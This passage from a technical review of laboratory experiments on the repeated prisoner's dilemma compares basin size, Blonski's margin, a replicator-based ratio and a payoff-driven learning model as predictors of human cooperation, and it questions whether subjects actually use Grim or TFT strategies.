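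In other sessions with the $9 cost, the group size changed unexpectedly after ten matches. When groups shrank from four players to two, first-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60% in the next match. Subjects had not yet played the two-player game, so they seem to have recognized that cooperation had become less risky, although a fresh start may also have encouraged them. When groups grew from two to four, cooperation fell only gradually, reaching 17% by the last match.

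The strongest evidence that beliefs matter comes from groups of four with the $9 cost that could exchange messages before each match. The messages changed neither the payoffs nor the calculated basin, but cooperation rose to 95% in first rounds and 80% in later rounds. The basin therefore predicts cooperation only when people cannot coordinate openly. People may also have cooperated because they felt obliged to keep promises made in the messages, but messages no longer raised cooperation when δ was lowered to 1/2, where cooperation is only just an equilibrium.

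### Rival predictors

Blonski and colleagues' condition suggests another measure, the amount by which δ exceeds the critical value. For the donation game this margin is δ − 2c/(b + c). It is positive exactly when ALLD's basin is below 50%, but the two measures can rank games differently. When c = 1, a game with b = 2 and δ = 0.75 has a margin of 0.08 and an ALLD basin of 33%, while a game with b = 1.2 and δ = 0.95 has a margin of 0.04 and an ALLD basin of 26%. The first game is therefore more favorable to cooperation by margin, but the second is more favorable by basin size.

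Dal Bó and Fréchette could not say which of the two measures predicts better because the measures were too closely correlated in the survey's data. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (2024) tested both on a larger set of 161 sessions and got slightly better predictions from the margin.

They also found that a simple learning model predicts cooperation better than the margin alone. In the model, the margin has a modest effect on whether a player cooperates at the start of the first match. After each match, the player becomes more likely to repeat the same opening move if the match paid more than constant mutual defection would have, and less likely if it paid less. The larger the difference, the stronger the effect. At b = 1.5, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, for example, a new player opens with cooperation 43% of the time. This rises to 66% after a match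 with five rounds of mutual cooperation, and falls to 31% after a match in which the player exploits a cooperator once and both then defect for four rounds.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested each method on sessions they had not used to fit it. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting a session's average cooperation rate, in percentage points:

| Method | Settings like those used for fitting | New kinds of settings |
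|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 23 | 30 |
| Margin alone | 14 | 16 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12 | 15 |
| Learning model | 12 | 13 |

The players in this model have no beliefs about their partners. They repeat actions that earned high payoffs, and in games with a large ALLD basin an opening defection tends to earn more. The correlation between basin size and cooperation therefore does not show that people weigh probabilities, as the belief interpretation assumes they do. The sudden rise in cooperation when groups shrank is harder to explain by past payoffs alone.

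Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposes a measure based directly on the replicator equation. It compares how strongly the dynamics pull a population towards cooperation and towards defection, adding up each pull over the whole of its basin. Schaefer argues that the ratio of these two totals contains more information than basin size. But with two strategies, the ratio depends only on the threshold share x*:

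(1 − x*)³(1 + x*) / [x*³(2 − x*)].

The ratio therefore ranks games exactly as basin size does. Schaefer adds a critical value, expecting people to start cooperating when the ratio approaches δ/(1 − δ). For that to happen, ALLD's basin must be below 50% at δ = 0.5, below about 40% at δ = 0.75 and below about 31% at δ = 0.9. Schaefer found this boundary in simulations of simple learning programs, whose cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8 with those of human subjects in comparable games.

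### Do people use the two strategies?

The basin calculation includes only ALLD and one reciprocal strategy. This simplification is less drastic for people than for the model populations discussed earlier. In 15 of 17 settings in the survey, most subjects' behavior fitted ALLD, Grim or TFT. Researchers either estimated strategies from subjects' choices or asked subjects to specify them. ALLC was usually rare, and WSLS never made up a sizable share.

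But people forgive more than Grim does. In the data of Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, subjects who had just been exploited cooperated in the next round 31% of the time, whereas both Grim and TFT would always defect. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021), an earlier version of the study on group size, contains another sign of forgiveness. If 24% of players open with cooperation and those players all use Grim, only about 6% of later choices should be cooperative, but the curve for two-player games gives 16%.

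*Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser 2013) proposes that people use a "semi-grim" strategy. They cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and choose at random if only one player cooperated. Breitmoser derives the critical δ of Blonski and colleagues from an equilibrium in this strategy, without comparing Grim with ALLD. So although the 50% line predicts cooperation successfully, this does not prove that people choose between those two strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five simple strategies, including suspicious TFT, exactly match 84% of play in matches of more than one round, once subjects have played a few matches. That figure includes many matches in which both players always cooperated or always defected, and semi-grim fits those matches equally well.

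### Do groups of subjects follow the replicator equation?

Dal Bó and Fréchette's six settings allow a rough check. If everyone who cooperated in the first round of the first match was a reciprocator, then under the replicator equation cooperation should rise when this starting share is above the threshold and fall when it is below. In five of the six settings, average cooperation over all matches differed from cooperation in the first match in the predicted direction. The exception was the setting with a threshold of 38%, where cooperation started at 57% and averaged 39%.

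The replicator equation also predicts that cooperation will keep moving until it reaches 0% or 100%, but it often did not. Sessions have few subjects, who learn mainly from their own matches and do not always choose what has earned the most. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated the exceptional setting for 10,000 matches with 14 learners per session. Cooperation started at about 47%, above the threshold, so the replicator equation predicts that everyone would end up cooperating. The median session ended at 40%, and the middle 90% of sessions ranged from 0% to 79%. Even with 1,000 learners per session, the range was 24% to 60%. It narrowed to between 44% and 49% only when every match also lasted exactly the expected number of rounds.
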